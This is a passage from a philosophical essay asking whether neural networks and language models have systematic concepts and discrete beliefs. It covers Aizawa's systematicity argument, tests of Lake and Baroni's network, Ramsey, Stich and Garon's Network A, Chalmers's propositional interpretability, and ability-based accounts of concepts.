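Kenneth Aizawa objected that reusable parts don't guarantee systematic thought either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a simple computer with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and a few verbs. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the same sentences with the names swapped. It builds its sentences from parts that always mean the same thing, yet it can't represent Mary loving John, even though it can represent John loving Mary. A richer grammar doesn't help. If the program can put "not" in front of any sentence, the computer can deny everything it can say, but it still can't swap the names.

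One could add a rule that any name may fill any slot. Aizawa compared such repairs to ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could account for this by assuming that the circles on which the two planets move stay in line with the Sun, but nothing else in his theory required that assumption. In Copernicus's theory, the observation follows from the arrangement of the orbits. By this standard, neither symbols nor networks explain systematicity, because each theory needs an extra assumption to produce it.

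Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could design a symbolic system with gaps, but point out that its rules would have to be more complicated. "Any name may fill any slot" is simpler than "only John may fill the first slot". They conclude that symbolic systems are systematic by default, which is weaker than saying that they must be. The strength of this default depends on where the rules come from. A programmer who writes them by hand will normally choose the simple rule. A learning process trained on a thousand examples of John as a lover and none of him as the one loved may produce a different rule, even if it works with symbols. The symbolic theory's advantage is therefore a matter of degree.

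Eponon and colleagues use Aizawa's argument against current AI. They regard techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as repairs like Ptolemy's to an architecture that neither requires nor prevents systematicity. But Aizawa's argument applies equally to symbolic systems, so it cannot show that neural networks are at a disadvantage. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They mention neural models' persistent difficulty with the ARC puzzles, which require working out an abstract rule from a few coloured grids. But an early version of OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 75.7% on the original version of the test in December 2024, and 87.5% with more computing power.

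### Has anyone met the challenge?

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed in *Nature* that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a small network on many miniature languages made of invented words. Some words stand for a coloured disc, and others for an operation such as "repeat the previous disc three times". For each language, the network saw a few examples and then had to translate a string it had not seen. Lake and Baroni reported that it did this at least as systematically as people.

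Goodale and Mascarenhas tested one version of the published network on 100 randomly generated strings in the language that Lake and Baroni had used for their main test, and varied which word stood for which colour. The network translated 51 of the strings correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none. It handled one complex string but often failed when a single colour word in it was replaced. On that altered string, it gave the intended answer 62% of the time when the colour it had to generalise to was green, and 16% when it was yellow. It had trained on operations whose results were two to eight discs long, and could not learn operations that produced a disc nine times or only once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any results of length four, it could not reliably produce results of that length, although it had trained on lengths three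 and five.

Woydt and colleagues took another version, which Lake and Baroni had trained separately, and ran it ten times on each question in the original test set. In the miniature language where it did worst, it was right 41% of the time, and it tended to confuse the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". They also found that, apart from the specific words and colours used, 179 of the 200 test languages combined operations in ways that had already occurred in training. A high score could therefore come partly from memory.

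These results are strong evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim about their own network. But Goodale and Mascarenhas also conclude that current neural networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain how a mind could be systematic. Their claim about behavior goes well beyond a small network trained for one task. The only general-purpose language model whose score on the task they report is GPT-4, a 2023 model that reached 58% in Lake and Baroni's tests. They give no reason to think that the strongest models of 2026 would fail in the same way.

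The other half of their conclusion would hold even if a network never made a mistake, because somebody would still have to explain why it behaved systematically. Woydt and colleagues suggest looking at the circuits that researchers have traced in language models. These are small groups of components that carry out a recognisable operation, and some may be symbols that emerged in training. If a circuit in some model applied one operation to whatever name filled a slot, it would explain why that model is systematic, but not why no network could be punctate, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. An evaluator who wants to know what a particular model believes doesn't need that more general explanation.

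### Beliefs that can act alone

The argument from the explanation of action bears more directly on whole beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, claim that ordinary talk about beliefs is committed to what they call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are

- functionally discrete: a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and one can be at work while another is idle;
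- semantically interpretable: each has a content, and people who share a belief with that content form a real psychological kind about which one can generalise;
- causally effective: they help to produce other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

To show that we think of beliefs as discrete, they describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else. This makes perfect sense to us. (He needs many other beliefs about cars and refrigerators to have had this one, but he can lose it without losing them.)

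In another of their cases, Alice goes to her office and has two reasons to go. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do so there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. Either pair of attitudes could have caused her to go, and we assume there is a fact about which one did. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, although she would have gone for the e-mail if she had not wanted to see him.

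They use Inspector Clouseau to make the same point about beliefs and inference. Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and ordinary psychology assumes that there is normally a fact about which he used.

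### A network that stores everything together

Ramsey and colleagues then built a network to which such questions do not seem to apply. The network, called Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", each coded as a string of 16 ones and zeros, until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one.

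The network has learned that dogs have fur, in the sense that it classifies that statement correctly. But no part of the network stores only this fact. All the statements pass through the same four hidden units, and almost every connection helps store information about many of them. Ramsey and colleagues argue that when the network classifies one statement, it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of another played a part.

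They also trained Network B, in the same way, on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". If the networks stored facts as a list of sentences, one could point to the added sentence. But the differences between Network A and Network B are scattered over many connections, and none of them corresponds to the new fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, yet Ramsey and colleagues find no shared feature of their units and connections that would make them the same kind of thing. So the networks lack discreteness, and "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't pick out a kind.

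They conclude that if networks of this sort are the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat. Their argument covers only networks that spread information widely, have hidden units with no meaning of their own, and compete with other psychological theories instead of describing how the brain implements one. They do not claim that the human mind works this way, and they expect some readers to reject the networks rather than accept that there are no beliefs.

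The example also shows that systematicity and discreteness, which representationalists tend to want together, can occur separately. The codes for all the statements about dogs begin with the same eight digits, and those for "have fur" end with the same eight whether the subject is dogs or cats, so the network receives its sentences in reusable parts. This probably helps to explain why it correctly accepted "Cats have legs", a statement it had not been trained on. The network therefore shows a little systematicity and no discreteness. A list of unanalysed sentences is discrete, since one can delete any item on it, but it is not systematic, because nothing on it generalises.

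### Could the beliefs be there after all?

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether a belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. "Dogs have fur" produces a pattern of four numbers in Network A, and no other statement produces quite the same one. They reply that such patterns are too brief to be beliefs, which last for years. The belief could instead be the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition lasts, but all such dispositions rest on the same connections. So we still can't say, as we do of Clouseau, that the belief about the hotel played a role and the belief about the train did not.

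Ramsey and colleagues concede more to another objection, that the network may store its facts separately in some way that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter one sentence across its memory, and someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. They accept that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, and they leave it to their critics to find one.

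Meng and colleagues have since edited a language model to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. Little else changed, which left the model in roughly Henry's condition after his nap. But Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the result is fragile. After an edit that moved the tower to Rome, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the input "Rome has a tower called". The method also seems to follow words more than concepts, since the model treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The edited states are more discrete than anything in Network A, but they look narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

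Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked a different part of the argument. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), they interpret it as assuming that if the units and connections that store one representation are causally active, then every other representation stored in them is active too. They offer a model as a counterexample. The assumption is too strong even for Network A. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight ones and eight zeros. A zero sends no signal, so half of the connections from the input units are idle while the network processes that statement, and a different set is idle for "Fish have scales".

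This doesn't yet reproduce the Clouseau case, because training on the other statements helped to set the connections that do carry a signal, so the information about those statements is never entirely uninvolved. If someone built a network in which it was, a defender of Ramsey and colleagues could answer that the network's representations were no longer truly distributed, and that it therefore fell outside their conditional. This answer is fair, but the more kinds of network it excludes, the less likely the conditional is to apply to human brains or to language models.

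Andy Clark favored connectionist networks and, according to Stich (1994), *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, called himself a "Neural Romantic". He still resisted the conclusion that there are no beliefs, and named his position "dog-legged realism". In his reply, Stich discusses this position together with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Counterfactuals offer a way to describe Alice without assuming separate inner parts.

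Alice might have gone for the e-mail even without the wish to see her assistant, so we can't show that this wish moved her by saying that she would otherwise have stayed at home. But suppose that she would have turned back if she had heard on the way that her assistant was ill, and would have walked on if she had heard that the e-mail was down. Then there is a clear sense in which she was going to see him. These facts about her might hold even if both wishes were spread over the same connections. Someone who insists that there must also be two separable states needs a reason to think that ordinary psychology requires them, beyond the pattern that the states are supposed to explain.

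The remaining step in the argument is from "no discrete states" to "no beliefs". Ramsey and colleagues admit there is no general rule for when a mistaken theory shows that its subject matter does not exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues instead compare beliefs to caloric, which turned out not to exist, because they think nothing in the network is similar enough to a belief. They call this a judgement call. If people did turn out to store information as Network A does, they would still remember where the keys are and act accordingly, so comparing beliefs to planets seems at least as good as comparing them to caloric. I would be surprised if many people gave up the word "believes" on learning how their memories work.

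### Chalmers's proposal for AI systems

Chalmers proposes looking for propositional attitudes inside AI systems, a programme he calls propositional interpretability. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and it matters a great deal whether it represents an outcome as a fact or as a goal. His long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

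Chalmers speaks of generalised propositional attitudes to avoid a dispute about whether AI systems have minds. These attitudes don't have to be mental states, and they include map-like representations that have no sentence-like parts. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. Because the notion is so broad, finding a generalised attitude in a language model doesn't settle whether the model believes anything in the sense that Galileo did.

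The basic log requires very little separation between the states underlying different beliefs. Chalmers says that propositional interpretability requires neither a language of thought nor an architecture built around beliefs and desires, and that a connectionist system could have propositional attitudes. Each entry in the log states what the system takes to be true at a given time, and a single internal state could make several entries true even if no separate part of it corresponds to each one.

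He would also like the log to include reasons, by linking each attitude to any earlier one that played a substantial part in producing it. To record that Clouseau, in the earlier example, relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train, the logger must be able to tell the two beliefs' contributions apart, either by finding separate states or by establishing the right counterfactuals. An evaluator who wants to know why a model acted, as well as what it took to be true, therefore needs the model's beliefs to be more discrete than the basic log requires.

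Chalmers's account does not require a judgement to have the same inner basis each time it appears in the log, but in practice the methods he surveys work best when something does recur. In one method, developed by Feng and colleagues, one probe picks out names in a short text, another picks out countries, and a third detects which name the model has bound to which country, so that researchers can read off that Greg lives in Italy. Because the probes can be reused for other people and places, researchers don't need a new one for every proposition. If a model encoded Greg differently in every context, it might still represent where he lives, but researchers would have to train a new probe for each context and check it against cases where they already knew the answer.

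Chalmers also considers questions on which a model's verdict changes with the prompt. He suggests that the model then makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief either way. A model might use one mechanism to supply the colour of bananas and another to accept the sentence "Bananas are yellow". Its verdict would be the same either way, so Chalmers's suggestion gives no reason to deny that it has a stable belief about their colour.

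## Whether a concept can be a general skill made of separate subskills

On both the common cause requirement and representationalism, what unifies a concept is something inside the thinker. On the ability view, by contrast, someone has the concept of a banana because she can tell bananas from lemons, say what a banana is, draw conclusions about bananas and notice when she has got something wrong about them. This view doesn't specify how she does these things, so a concept might consist of several subskills, each with its own mechanism.

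### What the ability view claims

Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts* (1957), treated concepts as abilities that people exercise when they make judgements, much as Evans later did. Geach held that anyone who has mastered the word "red" in some language has the concept of red, but he did not think that having a concept requires words. If a man with aphasia, who has lost the use of language through brain damage, can still play chess, Geach held that he has not lost the concepts he uses in the game.

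Anthony Kenny distinguished an ability from its exercise and from its "vehicle", the physical make-up that gives someone or something the ability. Whisky's power to make people drunk, for example, is distinct from its vehicle, the alcohol in the whisky. *Metaphysics of concepts* (Bulov, 2023) applies this distinction to concepts. The vehicle of a person's concept of a dog is the neural machinery she uses to recognise dogs or talk about them, and the concept is the ability this machinery gives her.

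Ruth Millikan's version, in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), concerns concepts of individuals, materials and natural kinds. She holds that having a concept of something means being able to reidentify it, or recognise it as the same thing, in many different conditions. People reidentify a friend by her face, voice, handwriting or name, and no single method is essential. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could therefore have many of the same concepts as people who see and hear.

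The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Millikan among the supporters of mental representations, so someone can hold that having a concept is an ability and still accept that representations exist. But many philosophers adopt the ability view because they doubt that representations explain anything. Michael Dummett warned against supposing that people understand their first language by translating it into an inner one. Even if a symbol came to mind whenever someone heard "banana", we would still need to explain what makes it stand for bananas, and appealing to another symbol would start a regress.

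Hans-Johann Glock objected that a concept has an extension, the set of things that fall under it, and an ability does not. Bananas, for example, fall under the concept of a banana but not under anyone's ability. Bulov replies that extensions may be useful fictions that belong to logic and not to psychology, or that the extension of a concept could be the set of things we associate with it. But if the second reply means the things one person associates with the concept, someone who took every plantain for a banana would be right about all of them. A simpler answer is that *having* a concept is an ability, which leaves open what the concept itself is. This is enough here, because an evaluator who attributes a concept to a system claims only that the system has it.

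### One disposition, many ways of showing it

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle explained how very different performances can express the same disposition. He distinguished dispositions that people show in one way from dispositions that they show in indefinitely many. A smoker shows his habit by smoking, but Jane Austen had to describe how the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acted, spoke, thought and felt in a great many situations to convey her particular kind of pride. Philosophers call dispositions of the second kind many-track.

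Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for pride itself as something hidden behind a proud person's performances. If having a concept is a many-track disposition, we shouldn't expect someone who has the concept to do the same thing, outwardly or inwardly, each time she uses it.

The case for allowing separate subskills can then be set out as a short argument:

1. To have a concept is to be able to do certain things, such as sort, infer and correct mistakes.
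2. We distinguish abilities by what they enable someone to do, and not by the mechanisms that realise them.
3. So if someone does these things through different mechanisms in different contexts, it does not follow that she has different concepts, or that she has none.

Multiplication is a familiar example of premise 2, since it counts as one ability whether someone remembers the answer or works it out. The conclusion removes one reason for denying that someone has a concept, but it doesn't show that any particular collection of mechanisms amounts to a concept.

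According to the encyclopedia entry, critics of premise 1 object that the ability view says little about mental processes, and that the best explanation of the abilities will appeal to representations anyway. They may be right about the explanation, but the argument is compatible with representations as long as they can differ from one context to another.

Bulov also follows Peter van Inwagen in saying that only agents have abilities. Van Inwagen counts a computer's power to perform a thousand calculations a second as a mere capacity. If so, a language model would have to be an agent to have any concept, however its mechanisms were arranged. Someone who finds this restriction arbitrary can replace "ability" with "capacity" in the argument, since premise 2 is just as plausible for capacities.

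### What makes several subskills one skill?

If mechanisms don't determine how many abilities someone has, something else must. Otherwise any list of abilities would count as one skill. Ryle's example of pride doesn't help identify what does, because we already know from the word "proud" which of the heroine's acts to group together. There are at least five candidates for what unites the subskills of a concept, and three cases to test them on.

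*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) describes a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The list would be too long for anyone to build the machine, but for an hour it would talk as sensibly as a person. Block concluded that it has the intelligence of a toaster, and few people would say that it has the concept of a banana.

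Another case is an arbitrary pair of abilities in one person, such as whistling and recognising spiders. It would be silly to call these subskills of a single concept.

The third case, from neurology, is visual agnosia, in which people can see but fail to recognise what they see. Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied one such patient, H.J.A., who had had a stroke. He could define a carrot well when he heard the word, but guessed that a drawing of one might be some kind of brush. It seems wrong to say that he had lost the concept of a carrot. Other patients lose a different part of the skill. Shea (2024), in the *Concepts* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cites patients who have lost the motor abilities that go with tools such as hammers but can still name pictures of the tools and say what they are for.

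A good account of unity should therefore exclude the machine and the arbitrary pair but include the patients.

| What unites the subskills | Block's machine | Whistling and spiders | H.J.A. |
|---|---|---|---|
| A managing ability | Excluded only if the manager must be specific to bananas | Not excluded | Included if his manager survives |
| A shared standard of correctness | Not excluded | Excluded | Included |
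| Mutual correction | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Learning that carries over | Excluded | Excluded | Partly included |
| Extension to new cases | Excluded only beyond its list | Not excluded | Included |

Bulov proposes that the concept of a dog consists of several abilities and a managing ability that coordinates them. The coordinated abilities include distinguishing dogs from other things, using the word "dog", comparing and combining images of dogs, and relating dogs to puppies and hounds. A person can have the concept without having all of these abilities, and can gain or lose some over time, which makes it easy to describe someone who only partly grasps a concept. The account is therefore consistent with H.J.A.'s case, as long as his managing ability survived the stroke.

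Bulov's main evidence for a manager is that people switch quickly between abilities that belong to one concept. He expects people to find it easier to explain what a tiger is after spotting a tiger than after spotting a chair. He cites a 1999 experiment by Dell'Acqua and Grainger, in which people responded faster and more accurately when a picture and a word concerned the same object or the same category of object. But as Bulov acknowledges, that experiment found no significant difference between showing a tiger and showing a horse before the word "tiger". Horses and tigers fall under different concepts, so a manager for the concept of a tiger can't explain the faster responses after a horse. A later study did find a difference when people saw the first item for longer, but stronger and weaker associations could equally explain that without a manager.

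Bulov considers one rival explanation, that the subskills are connected because they share a perceptual image. He rejects it because people have separate concepts of pyrite and gold even though the two look alike, and because infinity doesn't look like anything. He concludes that only a managing ability could connect the subskills. His objections to shared images are good, but they don't rule out other explanations. The subskills might be linked to one another directly, or a mental representation might connect them.

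Arbitrary pairs of abilities are a problem for the view that a concept is a general skill that coordinates separate subskills. A performer might practise whistling whenever she spots a spider until she could switch between the two without effort. She would then have an ability that coordinates the other two, but it would not be a concept. Block's machine also has a coordinator, the procedure that searches its list of stored responses. For the concept of a banana, one could exclude this procedure by requiring a coordinator that deals specifically with bananas, but one would then have to explain what makes a group of abilities concern bananas.

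A shared standard of correctness would explain why only some sets of subskills make up a general skill. Calling a plantain a banana is a mistake about bananas, and so is inferring that a banana must be a vegetable. Recognising bananas and drawing inferences about them are therefore both judged by what bananas are. Whistling and recognising spiders have no common standard, because whistling out of tune is not a mistake about spiders.

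*Two Kinds of Concept* (Piccinini 2009) describes an experiment that shows this condition can exclude real cases too. Barbara Malt and colleagues asked speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish to group 60 containers by similarity and also to name them. Speakers of all three languages grouped the containers in roughly the same way, but their names often divided the set differently from one language to another. So a speaker's names and her similarity groups can have different boundaries, and a container can fall inside one and outside the other. If so, her ability to name bottles and her ability to group containers by likeness are abilities to do different things, and an ability theorist should count them separately because their boundaries differ, regardless of the mechanisms behind them.

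The weakness of a shared standard is that Block's machine would also qualify as having the concept. Everything the machine prints about bananas is right or wrong depending on the same facts about bananas, but only its programmers cared about getting it right.

Requiring the subskills to correct one another deals with this problem. They do so if what a thinker gets from using one can lead her to revise what she gets from another. Suppose somebody alters a line on the machine's list so that it calls bananas blue. Thousands of other lines imply that bananas are yellow, but nothing in the machine would check the faulty line against them. In many conversations the machine would appear to correct itself ("Sorry, I meant yellow"), but these apologies are only further lines on the list. Testing whether a system's subskills correct one another therefore requires changing something inside it and seeing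 whether the rest responds, because transcripts alone can't show the difference.

H.J.A. passes this test. If someone tells him that the drawing shows a carrot, he can check that the object tapers and has feathery leaves, as he knows carrots do. His knowledge of carrots can therefore correct his guess from sight, even though he can't recognize the carrot by sight alone.

The condition can require at most that a thinker be able to revise her judgements once a conflict comes up. It cannot require her perception to change, because people who have measured the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion judge them equal but still see them as unequal. It also cannot require her to notice every conflict, since people overlook plenty of conflicts in what they think.

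A closely related criterion is whether learning carries over from one task to another. Someone who reads in a book that brown bananas are sweeter will probably choose brown ones for a cake, even though the book taught her nothing about choosing fruit. H.J.A. could learn a new fact about carrots by hearing it, but he couldn't apply it to a carrot in front of him until somebody told him what it was. His learning carried over to some tasks but not others, so this criterion gives a graded answer, which suits his condition.

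The ability to handle new cases is weaker evidence of a single general skill than it seems. Block's machine would stop replying after an hour, when its list runs out, but within that hour the list covers every sensible remark. The whistler can whistle new tunes and recognise spiders of species she has never seen in person, but this shows only that neither ability is a memorised list, which is no reason to count the two as parts of one skill.

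The most promising account combines a shared standard with mutual correction. The standard determines what the subskills are about, and correction connects them within one thinker. Learning that carries over from one subskill to another is good evidence of that connection. The account also applies to the speaker who has two states for every word, one for answering questions and one for judging statements. She might answer "John" when asked who is bald, then reject the statement that John is bald. If she can notice the conflict and revise one of her answers, her subskills belong to one concept of John. If nothing she does with one set of states ever affects what she does with the other, it is more accurate to say that she has two separate skills concerning the same man.

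A further question is how many of the subskills someone needs to have the concept. Bulov imagines a woman who chats fluently about tomtits and praises their black heads, but thinks they are mammals. He denies that she has the concept, because she can't categorise tomtits properly. But Shea recalls Tyler Burge's example of a person who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. Burge held that this person's concept still refers to a disease of the joints, which is why a doctor can correct him. The woman's case seems similar. If she would change her mind when an ornithologist explained that tomtits are birds, it is natural to say that she already had the concept and held a false belief about tomtits.

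### Do sorting and inferring presuppose the concept?

Jerry Fodor thought that any account of this kind is circular. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he uses "concept pragmatism" for the view that having a concept is at least partly the ability to sort things and draw inferences. He argues that people need the concept before they can do either in the relevant way.

Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept of a barker but not of a dog could sort dogs from everything else without a mistake. We might discover this by asking how she would sort a dog that never barks. But some concepts apply to exactly the same things in every possible case. Any closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so we couldn't tell from how someone sorts figures whether she is using the concept of a triangle or of a three-sided figure. Fodor concludes that only sorting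 *according to* the concept of a triangle shows that someone has it, and nobody can sort according to a concept she lacks.

Fodor's argument about inference uses the example of "and". One could define the word by the rule that the inference to "p and q" is valid if and only if p and q are both true. This definition is fine, but someone couldn't acquire the concept of conjunction by learning it, because the rule itself contains "and". Merely accepting the right inferences isn't enough either. Fodor imagines a disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept a conjunction just when they accept both of its parts, but for no reason. To have the concept, he thinks, they must accept the inference because they understand its premises and conclusion, which already requires the concept.

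Daniel Weiskopf and William Bechtel replied in 2004 that neither alleged circularity is real. In *Pragmatismo de conceptos y circularidad*, Erenfryd (2021) responds to the argument about sorting by pointing out that Fodor expects sorting alone to fix which concept someone has, whereas a concept pragmatist makes it only one condition among others. If concepts consist of several subskills, those that fail to distinguish two concepts separately may distinguish them together. Someone with the concept of a triangle will count corners if asked to justify her sorting, and someone who has only the concept of a three-sided figure will count sides. They sort in the same way but differ in what they say, check and infer.

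For inference, Erenfryd distinguishes representing a rule from conforming to it. He describes a learner who starts with no concepts. She makes sounds in various situations and moves from one sound to another, and other people correct her until her moves fit the norms that competent speakers follow. She never has to formulate a rule that contains the concept she is learning. In his reply, *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004), Georges Rey points to a resource in Fodor's own early work, the functional or computational definition. An electronic AND gate switches on only when both its inputs are on. The engineer uses the word "and" to describe it, but the gate doesn't need to understand her description to work. Rey also argues that Fodor's objection to sorting can be raised against Fodor's own theory of content.

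These replies remove the circularity, but they don't fully answer the worry about conjunctivitis. An AND gate conforms to the rule for conjunction but has no concept of it. On the account of unity above, this is because the gate has nothing else that could correct it. Someone who knows what "and" means can notice that she agreed to a conjunction too quickly, recheck one of its parts, and withdraw her agreement. If a victim of the disease could also do this, in every context, it would be less plausible that her agreement was just a symptom.

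Fodor's own proposal is that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs as such. This is also phrased as an ability, and McGinn objects in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that a concept is what normally gives rise to such an ability, so it can't be the same thing. McGinn imagines God repeatedly giving someone the ability to think about a thing without giving her the concept. An ability theorist can reply that someone who could think about dogs whenever she liked, for life, would have the concept. The reply is weaker if God supplies the ability afresh each time, because then nothing about her ensures that she can have the next thought. So the example gives some reason to think that the ability must have a basis in the thinker, but not that it must have a single basis.

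Fodor also raises a difficulty about combining concepts, which is harder to dismiss. Nobody can recognise every dog in every condition, so a pragmatist can require at most that people recognise good examples in good conditions. But good examples and conditions for two separate concepts needn't be good ones for the two combined. The best time to recognise something blue is in daylight, and the best time to recognise something that flies at night is at night, so someone who is good at both may be hopeless at recognising a night-flying bluebird, even though she can easily think about one. If having a concept consisted in being able to recognise examples of it, we couldn't explain why people who can think with two concepts separately can nearly always combine them.

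Bulov replies that people combine sets of abilities. If one concept involves abilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and another involves *d*, *e* and *f*, the combination might involve *a*, *d*, *f* and a new ability *g*, depending on the context. But he gives no general rule for which abilities drop out or where *g* comes from, so his reply only redescribes what has to be explained. A better response is to accept that recognition doesn't have to carry over into every combination, although the ability to say what would count as a night-flying bluebird, and to infer that it is a bird, does. People who can't recognise night-flying bluebirds may still have the combined concept, as H.J.A. had the concept of a carrot. An ability theorist still has to explain how the inferential subskills combine so freely, and the explanation may well involve representations with parts.

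### Does the variety show that there are no concepts?

Edouard Machery draws a more radical conclusion from the variety of what goes on when people use a concept. In *Doing without Concepts* (2009), he argues that psychologists should stop using the word. His reasoning, in outline, is this:

1. In psychology, a concept of dogs is a body of knowledge about dogs that people store in long-term memory and use by default when they categorise, infer and so on.
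2. People have several such bodies of knowledge for each category.
3. These have very little in common beyond fitting the definition in step 1.
4. A scientific kind should support many generalisations about its members, and "concept" doesn't, so psychologists should drop it and speak of the different bodies of knowledge instead.

Step 2 has good experimental support. Shea reviews three kinds of knowledge that psychologists have found. Prototypes are sets of typical features, and they explain why people are quicker to say that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Exemplars are memories of particular examples, which people rely on especially when they learn new, artificial categories. People also have small theories about what makes things the way they are. Children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat, so they can't be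 judging by typical features. Even for a single category, people use different kinds of knowledge on different occasions.

Step 4 is the doubtful one. Weiskopf (2020), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, accepts most of Machery's evidence but takes it to support pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concept. He argues that "concept" names a functional kind, whose members belong together because of the job they do. Thinkers with concepts can reason about things that aren't in front of them, bring together information from different areas and combine ideas without limit. Weiskopf thinks psychologists need the notion of a concept to explain these powers. Without it, they couldn't say how the prototypes people use in thinking, which can combine freely with other concepts, differ from those the visual system uses. Machery also relies on a distinction between "higher"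 cognitive processes and the rest, and Weiskopf suspects that the higher ones are just those that involve concepts.

Piccinini also thinks that Machery's proposal is premature, because nobody yet knows how many generalisations hold for all concepts, and one important generalisation might be enough. But he divides concepts differently. He argues that people have implicit concepts, which they share with other animals and use to recognise things, and explicit concepts, which they use in language and reasoning. His evidence is that each kind of process can work without the other. Some people can describe how to play tennis but can't play it, while touch typists generally can't say how the letters are arranged on the keyboard. People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can't recall new experiences but can still acquire new skills. Piccinini grants that this shows only that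 there are two systems, which could contain the same kind of concept. To show that the kinds differ, he argues that explicit concepts need a format that works with grammar, and that they can represent things such as negation, black holes and square roots, which implicit concepts probably can't.

If Piccinini is right, healthy people are quite like the imagined speaker with two states for every word.

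Machery's argument also threatens ordinary attributions less than it appears to. "Weed" isn't a botanical kind, and botanists have no use for generalisations about weeds as such, but weeds still exist. Similarly, psychologists might have no use for a single notion of a concept, but most adults would still have the concept of a dog. Machery distinguishes the psychologists' notion from one he ascribes to philosophers, on which having a concept of dogs is being able to have beliefs, desires and similar attitudes about dogs as dogs. His case for dropping the word "concept" concerns the psychologists' notion, while most people who ask whether a system has the concept of a banana mean something closer to the philosophers' notion.

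Pluralists disagree about how to count concepts. Weiskopf and Piccinini would say that someone can have several concepts of dogs, whereas Bulov would say that she has one concept whose make-up varies between people and over a lifetime. The difference often matters little, but it matters when the parts of someone's skill lead her to classify the same thing differently, as with Malt's speakers. If a speaker calls a container a bottle but groups it with other kinds of container when she judges similarity, it would be misleading to say only that she has *the* concept of a bottle.

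### Which versions still need a common state

Ryle, Geach and Kenny don't require the same state to recur each time someone uses a concept. They expect every ability to have some physical basis, but that basis can differ from one use to the next. Bulov defines his manager as an ability, so premise 2 applies to it too, even though it looks like a common cause. A person might coordinate her abilities by one mechanism in conversation and by another at the market. Bulov could insist on a single mechanism, since his evidence from fast switching concerns causes in the brain, but he would then be adding a claim to the ability view.

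Shea's position does include a common state. He holds that the information people draw on varies from one occasion to the next, but that a single type of mental representation gives them access to it. For example, someone uses different information when thinking about hunting birds than when thinking about keeping them as pets, but the same representation of birds. Shea can therefore accept all the variety Machery describes and still keep a recurring state. His account also resembles Bulov's, except that it has a representation where Bulov's has a managing ability.

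For mutual correction, subskills must be able to affect one another, but they don't have to do so through anything they all share. Connecting any four of the abilities that Bulov includes in the concept of a dog takes four links through a shared hub, six if each ability connects directly to every other, and three if corrections can pass along a chain. So economy alone doesn't favour a hub, although one broken link would divide a chain.

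Some links between subskills can pass through the world outside the head. A touch typist who can't say where the letter K is can pretend to type it and watch her finger. She then uses her ability to type to correct her ability to describe the keyboard. Something similar can happen in a language model because the text it produces becomes part of its input, so an answer from one mechanism can influence what another does next.

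Damaging a hub would have different effects from damaging a set of links. If someone relied on a hub, destroying it would impair all her subskills together, or at least everything that depended on coordinating them. Cutting a link would leave each subskill as good as before when tested alone, and the loss would appear only when she made a mistake using one subskill that she should have caught using another.

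## Whether a belief can be a pattern of behaviour with no single state behind it

Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, think that having a belief is just being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will look there if she wants one, offer one to a thirsty guest, and be surprised to find none. Dispositionalists think it is a mistake to look for a belief behind these dispositions, just as Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for pride behind the many things a proud person does and feels.

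### Fitting the profile of a believer

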